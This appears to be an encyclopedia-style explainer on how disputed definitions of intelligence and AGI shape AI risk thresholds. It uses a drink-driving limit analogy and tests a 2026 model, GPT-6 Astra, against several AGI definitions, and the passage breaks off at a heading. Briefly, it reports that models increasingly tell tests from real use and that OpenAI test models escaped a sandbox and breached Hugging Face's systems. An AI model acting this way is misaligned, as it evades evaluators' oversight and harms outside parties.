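# Disputes over what counts as intelligence and their effect on AI risk thresholds

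## What a risk threshold is made of

A risk threshold in artificial intelligence (AI) governance is a stated condition that triggers extra duties or safeguards when an AI system or its developer meets it. AI companies set these thresholds in their safety policies, and governments set them in law. Some thresholds depend on words whose meaning philosophers and scientists have never agreed on, such as intelligence, awareness and understanding. Others use substitutes for those words, but people dispute the substitutes too. These disputes have practical effects because a system may meet a threshold under one reading of a word but not under another.

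*Intelligence* usually means an ability to solve problems and reach goals across many settings, but it has no consensus definition. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) notes this before setting the word aside. *Understanding* means grasping what something means or why it holds. People disagree about whether a system that answers correctly has grasped anything or has reproduced patterns from its training text. *Awareness* can mean holding and using information about one's surroundings or oneself, or it can mean having conscious experience, and people easily confuse the two.

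*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is a label for AI about as broadly able as people. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists eight definitions, from doing most economically valuable work to automating AI research. It also shows how much the wording affects forecasts. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence" and 2116 for "full automation of labor", partly because the second also requires businesses to adopt the technology. *Superintelligence* means AI far more able than people in most or all intellectual work, though legal definitions differ.

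### The seven parts, in a drink-driving limit

A threshold has seven parts: a concern, a concept that names it, a proxy, a measurement, a cut-off, someone who decides, and a duty that follows. The alcohol limit for drivers is a familiar example.

The *concern* is the harm someone wants to prevent. NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, counted 11,904 deaths in alcohol-impaired driving crashes in the United States in 2024. The *concept* is the word for the source of the harm, here impairment, or driving "under the influence". American police at first applied the concept directly, by watching the driver, and defendants could easily challenge the resulting convictions, according to the National Academies' *Getting to Zero Alcohol-Impaired Driving Fatalities* (2018).

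A *proxy* is something easy to measure that stands in for what a threshold is meant to limit. Breath-testing devices, which arrived in the 1930s, made blood alcohol concentration a practical proxy for drunkenness. Officers who disagree about whether a driver seems drunk will seldom disagree about the reading. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says AI thresholds should likewise be specific enough that several evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict.

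The *measurement* is the procedure that puts a value on the proxy, and it depends on its own assumptions. A breath device estimates blood alcohol by assuming that 0.100 grams of alcohol in 210 litres of deep-lung breath corresponds roughly to 0.100 grams in 100 millilitres of blood. Investigators who lack a sample from the time of a crash sometimes estimate the level by working backwards from the driver's sex, weight and height and an assumed rate of elimination, which is less accurate.

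The *cut-off* is the value at which the verdict changes. The evidence on alcohol doesn't point to an obvious one. In a review of 112 studies described by the National Academies, 27 per cent found significant impairment by a blood alcohol concentration of 0.039%, 47 per cent by 0.049% and 92 per cent by 0.079%. Legislators have chosen different cut-offs. New York accepted 0.15% as proof of intoxication in 1941, every state had come down to 0.08% by August 2005, and Utah went to 0.05% at the end of 2018. In July 2026 Singapore's government proposed lowering its limit from 80 to 30 milligrams per 100 millilitres, or from 0.08% to 0.03% (Sun, 2026, *Lower alcohol limits, jail for first-time drink-driving offenders proposed*). Parliament passed lower limits that August (CNA, 2026, *Law passed to lower drink-driving limits, impose harsher penalties for dangerous driving*), changing the cut-off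 but keeping the same concern, concept and proxy.

*Who decides* covers two jobs, since one body sets the cut-off and others apply it. American states set their own blood-alcohol limits for drivers, but Congress has pressed them to adopt 0.08%. In 1998 it offered $500 million in grants to states that did, and only two more had done so two years later. Congress then threatened to withhold highway money, and by 2004, 45 states had adopted the limit. Police officers decide whether to test a driver, and courts rule on the results.

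The *duty* is what follows from the verdict: a fine, the loss of a licence, an ignition lock that requires a breath test, or jail. Under a per se law, it follows from the number alone. A driver over the limit is guilty even if they steer perfectly, because the prosecution needs no further proof of impairment. The concept of impairment explains why the law exists but isn't used to reach the verdict.

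An AI threshold can be taken apart in the same way. The right-hand column below is an invented example.

| Part | Drink-driving limit | Invented AI threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Concern | Deaths on the road | A system carries out a harmful project before anyone notices |
| Concept | Impairment | "Can plan" |
| Proxy | Alcohol in the blood | Length of the projects it finishes unaided |
| Measurement | Breath or blood test | Fifty software projects, with stated tools and time |
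| Cut-off | 0.08% in most US states | Success on half the projects that take a skilled person a week |
| Who decides | Legislature, police, courts | The developer's safety committee |
| Duty | Fine, lost licence, jail | Stronger security before release |

The row on who decides shows a real difference between the two fields. Drivers do not choose their own limit or hold the breath device, whereas AI companies with safety policies commonly choose the concept, run the tests and apply the result to themselves. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, consider regulators the most legitimate people to say how much risk is acceptable. (They reserve the term "risk threshold" for limits on the likelihood and severity of harm. The wider sense here takes in limits on capability and computing power too.)

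Koessler and colleagues' main argument is that companies should base decisions primarily on capability thresholds, and use risk estimates to help choose those thresholds. Training compute is easy to measure, and developers can forecast it early, but it is a weak indicator of harm. A model's capabilities are a closer proxy but harder to test. An estimate of the risk itself would be closest, and some industries use one. American aviation rules, for example, allow a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. For AI, such estimates are still too unreliable to be the main basis for decisions.

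### One phrase under three definitions

LawAI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review of 101 definitions of advanced AI, lists long-horizon planning among the critical capabilities it collects from earlier work. That makes "can plan" a fair phrase to test, and at least three kinds of definition fit it.

A system meets a *behavioural definition* through its observed behaviour in a test, whatever produces that behaviour. Under a behavioural definition of planning, a system can plan if it writes out a sequence of allowed moves that reaches a given goal. A system that had stored the answer to every puzzle in the test would pass.

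A system meets a *functional definition* when some internal state or process plays a particular role. Under such a definition, "can plan" means that the system represents possible future situations, compares them, and uses the comparison to choose what it does next. A system that only retrieves stored answers does not meet this definition. Evidence that a system can plan in this sense has to come partly from research on the inner workings of models. Harding and Sharadin accept such research as a legitimate place to look for success in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024).

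A *capability-based definition* concerns what a system could achieve, or help someone achieve, under stated conditions. By this definition, a system can plan if, given certain tools and a month to work, it would reliably complete a large project or enable a novice to do so.

The three definitions can give different results for the same system. A program that finishes month-long projects by trial and error, without ever looking ahead, meets the capability-based definition but fails the functional one. A system with an elaborate internal search may still fail the behavioural test because someone worded the instructions badly. Which result matters depends on the concern. Whether the system looks ahead hardly matters if the fear is that large harmful projects will get finished, but it matters a good deal if the fear is that the system will anticipate its overseers and work around them.

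Some definitions belong to none of these kinds. A definition by *input* is based on what went into a system, usually the number of arithmetic operations in its training. Sarma and colleagues call such measures comparatively observable but crude, since the same input can yield different abilities and developers can aim to stay just under the threshold. A definition by *economic effect* is based on how a system changes the world. "Transformative AI" means AI that changes society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Regulators would find this definition hard to use because, as LawAI points out, one may only be able to tell in retrospect that a system qualified. American factories took two to four decades after first adopting electricity to show productivity gains across the sector. AI may spread much faster, but a duty triggered by measured effects will still begin only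 after those effects have occurred.

Finally, definitions based on *inner experience* depend on whether it feels like anything to be the system. That question would remain open even if a system planned superbly under all three readings above. *Just aware enough* (2026), a paper on testing awareness in artificial systems, describes evaluation as a source of structured evidence from which people might infer internal states they can't access directly.

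### From test behaviour to capability

A test records what a system did on one occasion, so a claim about capability goes beyond the test result because it covers what the system would do on other occasions. Harding and Sharadin propose, roughly, that a model has the capability to do a task if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". They use "tried" without assuming that models are agents.

Their running example is Kevin, who may be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. In a badly lit room, he might fail despite having the skill. He might also score perfectly without it, because he has memorised these particular vases or because he sorts them by condition and the forgeries happen to be more damaged. Tests of models can mislead in both ways. Changing the prompt can turn failure into success without any change to the model. A model instructed to answer "57" to every question will get 23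 + 34 right without having shown that it can add.

Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, put the same point in terms of statistics. Most AI benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) report an average, which makes sense if

score = ability + random error

and the errors cancel out over many questions. For language models they often do not. Rewording a question shifts performance systematically, so the equation needs another term:

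score = ability + effect of wording + random error

A benchmark usually contains one wording of each question, so nobody can average the extra term away. The score also depends on the theory used to calculate it. Item response theory, which underlies many standardised exams, treats ability as a hidden quantity and gives more weight to questions that sharply separate strong candidates from weak ones, so two AI models with the same percentage of right answers can receive different ability estimates. If a cut-off lay between those estimates, the choice of statistical model would determine which developer had extra duties.

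A popular way to avoid arguing over the word "intelligence" is to use a different one. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* replaces it with "capability" under a stated test protocol, on the ground that capability is clearly observable. Evaluators can observe performance under the protocol, but they have to infer capability in the sense that matters for safety, which includes what happens with better tools or a more determined user. The replacement is still an improvement, because everyone then knows which conditions to argue about. It also leaves out propensity, or what a system tends to do. A system able to plan a harmful project may have no tendency to start one, and *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) treats propensity as a separate thing to measure.

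### Triggering too early and too late

A threshold triggers too early if it puts duties on a system that poses little of the danger in question, and too late if dangerous systems have already fallen below it without triggering any duties.

A drink-driving limit can allow dangerous driving or prohibit safe driving. According to NHTSA, 2,028 people died in 2024 in American crashes in which a driver had a blood alcohol concentration between 0.01% and 0.07%, which is mostly legal for adults outside Utah. Alcohol may not have caused all of those deaths, but the NTSB (2023), the US transport safety board, cites a figure that drivers from 0.05% to just under 0.08% had at least seven times a sober driver's risk of a fatal single-vehicle crash. Utah's fatal crash rate fell by 19.8% between 2016 and 2019, a period in which the state lowered its limit to 0.05%, and arrests did not rise markedly. The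 usual example of someone for whom the limit is too strict is the experienced drinker who can still drive safely above it. Fewer drinkers can do this than believe they can, since the studies that the National Academies cite found that tolerance makes drinkers feel more alert without improving their memory or motor control.

Lowering a cut-off reduces late errors but increases early ones. Only a better proxy or measurement can reduce both. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here because dangerous systems may be rare. If one system in a hundred is dangerous, a test that clears all of them is 99% accurate even though it misses the dangerous one.

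For AI, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe the choice as an "evidence dilemma". Governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive data. Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly asked whether a capability *could* lead to large-scale harm and neglected how likely that was, which can make thresholds too strict. But Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release. How to balance these errors depends on how much harm each would do, which no definition can settle.

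Bad verdicts also need different repairs, depending on which part of the threshold caused them. The Outer Space Treaty banned weapons of mass destruction "in orbit", and the Soviet Union developed a system that could carry nuclear weapons through space without technically placing them in orbit. Perfect tracking equipment would not have helped, because the problem was the treaty's wording. American export controls of the 1990s covered computers above 195 million theoretical operations per second, and officials had to revise that number six times within a decade as ordinary machines overtook it. LawAI classifies both cases as "governance misspecification", but the treaty needed a different concept, while the export rules needed regular updates to the cut-off.

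A bad verdict from an AI threshold can come from the concept, the measurement or the decider. One way to tell which is to imagine two competent evaluators with a complete record of what a system does, and how, under every relevant condition. If they still disagree over whether it "can plan", the concept is at fault. If the record would settle the question but the tests never produced it, the measurement is at fault. If both evaluators agree that the system exceeds the threshold, but the company or regulator rules otherwise or moves the cut-off after seeing the result, the decider is at fault and a better definition would not have helped.

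## Definitions of general intelligence, applied to one model

In September 2026, two executives said that AGI had arrived with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had just released. Other researchers looked at the same published results and disagreed. Several careful definitions of general intelligence already existed, and testing Astra against each can show whether the disagreement came from the concept, from missing measurements or from the people making the announcement.

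### Reward across every environment

In 2007 Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments. People don't come into the definition at all. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, count it as a rare attempt at formal precision in a field full of metaphor. The formula is

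Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The agent, π (pi), is a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far. An environment, μ (mu), takes in the agent's actions and gives back observations and rewards. It could be a maze, a card game or a market. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. Σ adds up one term for every environment that a computer program could generate, and the total, Υ (upsilon), is the agent's universal intelligence.

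The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simpler environments more weight. If the shortest program for an environment is 10 bits long, the weight is 1/1,024, and at 20 bits it is 1/1,048,576. An agent that collects 0.9 of the reward in the simpler environment and 0.1 in the other has a combined weighted score about nine times that of an agent with the reverse results.

Nobody can compute Υ. Finding K(μ) exactly requires showing that no shorter program generates the same environment, and some shorter programs may run forever without producing anything. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell which programs will eventually stop. A researcher who finds a 500-bit program for a maze knows that K is at most 500, but can't in general rule out a 300-bit one. K also depends on the programming language. A maze that needs 500 bits in one language may need 200 in another, which can change which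 of two agents ranks higher.

### How efficiently a system learns

François Chollet objected in 2019 that skill is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can buy it with enough training data or enough engineering for the particular task. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. His full formula is long, but at its core is a fraction, averaged over a stated range of tasks:

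intelligence = difficulty of generalising ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

The difficulty of generalising is how far the task goes beyond what the system has already encountered. Suppose two programs reach the same standard at an unfamiliar card game, one after 20 practice games and the other after 20 million. The first scores far higher on Chollet's fraction, despite having the same skill. It would not have this lead if its developers had built in the rules of similar games, because that added prior knowledge would lower its score.

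Chollet also expresses these quantities as lengths of shortest programs, so his measure has the same problem as Legg and Hutter's. In practice, researchers use a proxy, the ARC-AGI series of puzzles, which he designed to reward learning on the spot.

### Work that people pay for

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". The definition sets no condition on how the system learned or reaches its answers, so a machine that did most jobs by looking up stored procedures would qualify.

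The word "most" in the charter is ambiguous because it could refer to hours, wages or the number of occupations. Fletcher and Khan describe a more exact version from Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. An AI agent passes his "Economic Turing Test" for a job if an employer hires it without knowing that it is an AI. Mann sets the threshold at passing for half of all jobs, weighted by money, though he calls the result "transformative AI" and avoids the term AGI.

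Google defines general intelligence as being "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". Unlike a definition based on outperforming people at valuable work, this one excludes physical work such as plumbing, includes unpaid tasks such as puzzles, and requires a system only to equal people.

### Levels of performance and breadth

Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced the single line with a grid in 2023. One side of the grid is breadth, and a system is either narrow or general. The other side is performance, which has six levels:

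| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| No AI | Ordinary software |
| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone |

To count as general at a given level, a system must perform at that level on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. A chess program can therefore be superhuman and still be narrow. A chatbot that does many things passably counts as general, but only at the Emerging level. Morris and colleagues wrote that "Competent AGI" corresponds to what many earlier writers meant by AGI.

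A percentile has meaning only for a given task and group of people. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* noted that the proposal did not specify which tasks to use, how many of them make a system general, or how to set the human baselines. Morris told the magazine that choosing the right tasks was still a matter for research. Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) partly addresses these omissions with a taxonomy of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match and a framework for testing systems across them.

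### Ten abilities of a well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It specifies these abilities using Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built up over a century by looking for groups of mental tests on which the same people tend to do well. The theory divides intelligence into broad abilities and many narrower ones. The paper uses ten of the broad abilities, each counting for a tenth of the total score, and a system has to reach 100% to be AGI.

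| Ability (10 points each) | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Describe the end of the Cold War | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a probability problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse it | 2 | 4 |
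| Long-term memory storage | Recall a conversation from yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses of a pencil, without inventing facts when asked about history | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | React at once to a signal | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

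A high total can hide serious weaknesses. Planning is worth one point out of a hundred, so a system that couldn't plan at all could still score 99%. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system that scored 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they advise publishing the full profile of scores.

They also admit that other weightings would be reasonable, and the choice affects the score. If memory storage counted for 30 points and the other nine abilities shared the remaining 70, GPT-5 would score 44%. Without memory storage, it would score 63%. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to simple addition, arguing that a severe deficit in one ability should lower the whole score, as it tends to in people. Multiplying the ten results together, an extreme way to do that, would give GPT-5 a score of zero.

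The framework is a list of tasks with no automatic test. Anyone can grade a model by hand, though few seem to have tried, and two graders may reach different totals. In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the framework's website, and no score for Astra appears to have been published since.

### The claims about Astra

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, introduced Astra to reporters on 3 September 2026 and told them, "Welcome to the AGI era." He was less definite in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, where he said the model that crosses most people's threshold for AGI might be the previous one, Astra or the next one.

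Three days after the launch, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". The Next Web (2026) pointed out that Huang had sold OpenAI the chips and was replying to the man whose company built the data centre. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, called the post "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat".

On 10 September 2026, the AGI Society, a researchers' association with its own conference and journal, published *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang*. The paper found that neither man had named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. It then compared Astra's published results with the many tests that researchers have proposed, and observed that none of those tests is generally accepted.

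The Society was careful to distinguish what each system had done. Achievements spread over several models don't show that any one of them is general. Within days of the claims, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. A stronger, unreleased model had produced the proof, and Astra had formalised and checked it.

The evidence on Astra is enough for a verdict under some definitions.

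Legg and Hutter's definition leaves undecided whether the model is generally intelligent. No better test could change this, because their measure of intelligence, Υ, is uncomputable. The AGI Society's list includes a related test that can be run in practice, the Anytime Universal Intelligence Test, which generates interactive environments and scores how well an agent adapts to them. But even a good estimate of Υ would only place the model on a scale, and the formula has no cut-off at which intelligence becomes general.

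Whether Astra meets Chollet's definition is undecided. Astra did very well on ARC-AGI-3, the current version of the ARC puzzles, and needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. That is strong evidence that it can learn from little experience. But the definition also takes prior knowledge into account, and nobody outside OpenAI knows what knowledge Astra brought to the puzzles from its training. Information Age reported that ARC Prize, which runs the test, said "we are not claiming that it is AGI".

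On a plain reading, Astra does not meet the definition in OpenAI's charter, which requires a system to "outperform" humans at "most" economically valuable work. Much of that work is physical. If building, driving and nursing count, a system without a body would have to beat people at nearly everything done at a desk to reach "most". If the definition covered only work at a computer, the question would be undecided. Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of office workflows, and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, which covers complex professional work. Those percentages show how much Astra got right, but judging whether it outperforms people requires their scores on the same tasks.

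Astra meets DeepMind's definition of Emerging general intelligence, but whether it reaches the Competent level is undecided. Morris and colleagues placed ChatGPT at the Emerging level in 2023, and Astra is far stronger. Judging whether Astra is Competent requires a list of tasks and skilled adults' results on each. Astra's 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, would put it well above that level in mathematics, but this is little evidence about its performance on "most" tasks.

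Astra probably doesn't meet the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which requires a score of 100%. Nobody has published a score for it, but one confirmed gap is enough to fail. The most likely gap is memory storage. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* reports that what Astra learned during the ARC-AGI-3 games disappeared when the run ended.

Forrester, a consultancy, nonetheless says Astra qualifies as AGI under a definition it had published in August 2025. The definition's lowest grade requires a system to learn, collaborate and build tools, but only within one domain and under close supervision. Forrester considered the tool-building requirement met because Astra wrote its own software libraries during the games, but it found the case for collaboration weaker, calling it "the thin leg".

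### Four choices behind the verdicts

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that calling a system AGI is neither true nor false until the speaker has specified what the claim is relative to. He writes the claim as AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B), where A is the system, T is a family of tasks, μ is how often each task comes up (unrelated to Legg and Hutter's μ), Π is the way of scoring, and B is the budget of computing power, time, practice and tools. The table shows how each definition makes the four choices that are important for Astra, or leaves them unspecified.

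| Definition | Which humans | Which tasks | What help | How reliably | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | None | Every computable environment | Not specified | On average | Undecided |
| Chollet | None | A stated range | Prior knowledge and practice lower the score | A stated skill level | Undecided |
| OpenAI's charter | "Humans" | Most valuable work | Little, as the system is "highly autonomous" | Not specified | No |
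| DeepMind's levels | Skilled adults, by percentile | Most of a wide range of non-physical tasks | Left open | Left open | Yes at Emerging, undecided at Competent |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A well-educated adult | Ten abilities | Outside search counts as a workaround | Every task | Probably no |
| Forrester | None | One domain at a time | Close supervision | Not specified | Yes |

The best-known academic argument that AGI already exists depends on which humans AI is compared with. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks made it in *Nature* early in 2026, months before Astra. They begin with the common idea that a general system can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, and ask who "a human" is. If it means the best expert at each task, no person qualifies as generally intelligent either. Marie Curie, for example, won Nobel prizes in physics and chemistry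 but was not an expert in number theory.

People credit one another with general intelligence on much weaker evidence, namely a reasonable breadth of abilities with reasonable depth in each. Chen and colleagues argue that current language models meet that standard. They add that general intelligence requires neither perfection nor a humanlike mind, and that it differs from superintelligence.

This is a good argument against setting the standard too high, including at the 100% threshold used by Hendrycks and colleagues. They concede that a perfect score represents someone who has mastered everything tested, which is more than a college degree implies. Many well-educated adults would fall short. But a more ordinary human standard doesn't remove every objection. Almost any adult can remember a conversation from yesterday, so a model that can't lacks something ordinary people have.

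Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford University declared in 2023 that AGI was already here. Agüera y Arcas made the case again in an interview with Musser after Astra's launch, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. He treats generality and level of ability as separate, so a pocket calculator can be superhuman but narrow. He considers the first large language models general because, although they could barely write a good paragraph, people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things, including many that nobody had trained them for.

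Under this definition, Astra is AGI, and so are far weaker models from several years earlier. The definition is coherent, and it corrects the common habit of using "general" to mean "very clever". But it would make a poor risk threshold today because it doesn't distinguish Astra from its predecessors.

At the other end, Marcus and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, drew up ten very different tasks and agreed that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. Forrester complains that several of the ten, which include writing books of Pulitzer Prize quality, would require superintelligence. The complaint is fair if AGI means matching an ordinary person. Marcus also co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, which sets a different test.

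Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, told Musser that Astra only does faster what he could do himself. That alone is a weak objection, since a system that can do whatever an accomplished researcher asks of it sounds fairly close to human level. His main objection is that Astra has no creative spark. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model with helping to solve long-standing mathematical problems. This counts against his view, unless a creative spark requires choosing the problem as well as solving it.

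Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard software around it and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. Which score counts as Astra's depends on whether this memory is treated as part of the system or as outside help.

Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for workarounds that they regard as hiding a model's weaknesses. For example, a model with no lasting memory can keep a whole project in its working memory, and a model that misremembers facts can look them up. They expect working memory to run out on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. Brockman takes the opposite view in the Stratechery interview. He considers it a detail whether a system remembers by changing its internal weights or by writing notes on a scratchpad, so long as it learns from people and adapts to them.

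The two positions define memory differently, one by function and the other by behaviour, and even a full record of Astra's behaviour would not settle which is right. For most dangers, Brockman's view seems more useful, because a system that can pursue a harmful project for a month is dangerous even if it needs a notebook to do so.

Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, another early user of the term, counts a much earlier form of help, the training data. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the whole internet. It would have read far less than a person and learned more from it. This amounts to using Chollet's fraction with all of the training data in the denominator. But few people care how much a new colleague had to read to become competent, and a regulator worried about what Astra can do this year has little reason to care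 how much data it was trained on. That would matter more to someone asking how Astra will cope with a situation that nobody has written about.

Definitions also differ in how they treat help from a user. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a framework for judging AGI claims, notes that the psychometric definition doesn't specify whether a system qualifies if a person has to prompt it to perform well. OpenAI's charter is stricter because it requires AGI to be "highly autonomous", which hardly describes a system that waits for detailed instructions.

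Whether Astra counts as AGI can depend on how reliably it must succeed. The Chinese business outlet Huxiu reported in *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) that Astra can work alone for 12 hours if a 50% success rate is acceptable, but for only 70 minutes if the required rate is 80%. If AGI is defined as "able to do a full day's work", Astra would qualify at the 50% rate but not at 80%.

In Majumdar's notation, one can score a system by its average result over all tasks, or by the result it reaches on, say, 95 tasks out of 100. A brilliant but erratic system does well on the average and badly on the stricter measure. None of the company definitions specifies which measure to use. The choice should depend on the purpose. An employer may need the stricter measure, but an attacker who can try again after each failure may be satisfied with a system that succeeds half the time.

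### A vague destination still has a direction

Some people reject the term altogether. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American that there is no such thing as general intelligence, in machines or in people. Different problems need different abilities, and strength in one can mean weakness in another. For example, what makes young children fast, flexible learners also makes them poor long-term planners. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, takes a milder view in Information Age, that the word "general" probably means there will never be a single test of general intelligence.

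The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving answers those who call the term incoherent by arguing that people can head towards a vague destination, and that its vagueness becomes apparent only as they get close. Someone driving from Madrid to the Alps knows which way to go, and doesn't need to ask where the Alps begin until they reach the foothills.

The psychometric scores support his view. GPT-5 equalled or beat GPT-4 on all ten abilities, so no choice of weights could put GPT-4 ahead. The weights affect only how far GPT-5 fell short of general intelligence.

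Irving's point also helps show the limits of Majumdar's result that a tiny change in the mix of tasks can overturn a verdict of AGI. If scores run from 0 to 1 and an evaluator swaps one task in a hundred for another, the average can move by at most 0.01. The verdict can therefore change only for a system whose average was already within 0.01 of the threshold. A requirement about the worst cases is more sensitive to such swaps.

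A definition that only gives a direction may be enough for research planning or a long-range forecast. A risk threshold has to be usable as a model approaches it, because that is when someone must decide whether the duties begin. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, told Scientific American that a regulation to fit every definition of AGI is "simply impossible". A legislator could choose one definition and fill in the four blanks, and running the tests would then settle most of the dispute over Astra.

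Even so, the result might have little to do with danger. Hendrycks and colleagues list kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including one that could engineer a pandemic pathogen and another that could run cyberattacks on power grids. A system could do either while scoring zero on rhythm, reaction time and memory of the previous week. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Axios, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). The breach would have been just as serious whether or not those models counted as AGI.

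## How tests for machine intelligence changed after machines passed them

For most of AI's history, people tested machines for intelligence with tasks that only humans could do, such as winning at chess or holding a conversation. Machines can now do both. After each success, some people decided that the task had never required intelligence, and others accused them of moving the goalposts. The accusation matters for risk thresholds because duties that depend on a machine passing a test will never take effect if people withdraw every test that a machine passes.

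The *AI effect* is the tendency to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. The computer scientist Larry Tesler put the idea into one sentence around 1970, and Douglas Hofstadter made it famous in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". Tesler later said that his actual words were "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". This is a stronger claim because it is about intelligence itself, not just what a research field calls its work.

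The other usual source is Pamela McCorduck's history of the field, *Machines Who Think*, also published in 1979. She described a chorus of critics who met each new program with "that's not thinking". She also thought the pattern arose partly because useful programs moved into the industries that used them, where people stopped calling them AI. AI researchers were left with the problems they had not yet solved.

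The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin found a related effect in the general public in 2023. People who had just read about advances in AI rated distinctively human attributes as more essential to being human than other participants did. This is evidence that news about machines can change how people describe themselves, but it's weaker evidence about AI researchers, who may drop a test because they have learned something about it.

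### Chess and Go

In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first AI programs, said that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would "seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". In 1979 Douglas Hofstadter guessed that only a program with general intelligence would beat everyone at chess, and that such a program might turn down a game because it preferred to talk about poetry.

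IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½ in May 1997. It examined about 200 million positions a second on specially built chips and could only play chess. Hofstadter had already given up his guess. In February 1996, after an earlier version won a single game against Kasparov, he told the *New York Times*, "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He compared playing chess without thought to flying without flapping one's wings.

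Hofstadter guessed in 1979 that only a generally intelligent program could become chess champion. After Deep Blue showed that a narrow program could, he changed his mind about chess but not about intelligence. His 1979 standard for intelligence included wanting to talk about poetry, so Deep Blue was not intelligent by that standard either.

Attention then moved to Go, which has far too many possible positions for Deep Blue's kind of search. In July 1997, George Johnson wrote in the *New York Times* that if a computer beat a Go champion, it would be a sign that AI was becoming as good as real intelligence. The astrophysicist Piet Hut told him that such a win might take a hundred years.

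In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one. AlphaGo combined search with neural networks trained on human games and on games it played against itself. Within days, *IEEE Spectrum* published "Why AlphaGo Is Not AI", in which the roboticist Jean-Christophe Baillie argued that real intelligence needs a body and contact with the world.

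Later evidence supports some of this caution. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, another superhuman Go program, by exploiting a weakness that a computer had found. A human expert would probably have noticed what he was doing. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) goes further and attributes machine success at Go to "memorization-and-retrieval shortcuts". That description fits AlphaGo poorly, because it beat Lee partly with a move it estimated only one human player in 10,000 would choose. But Go, like chess, turned out not to need general ability.

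### Five minutes of conversation

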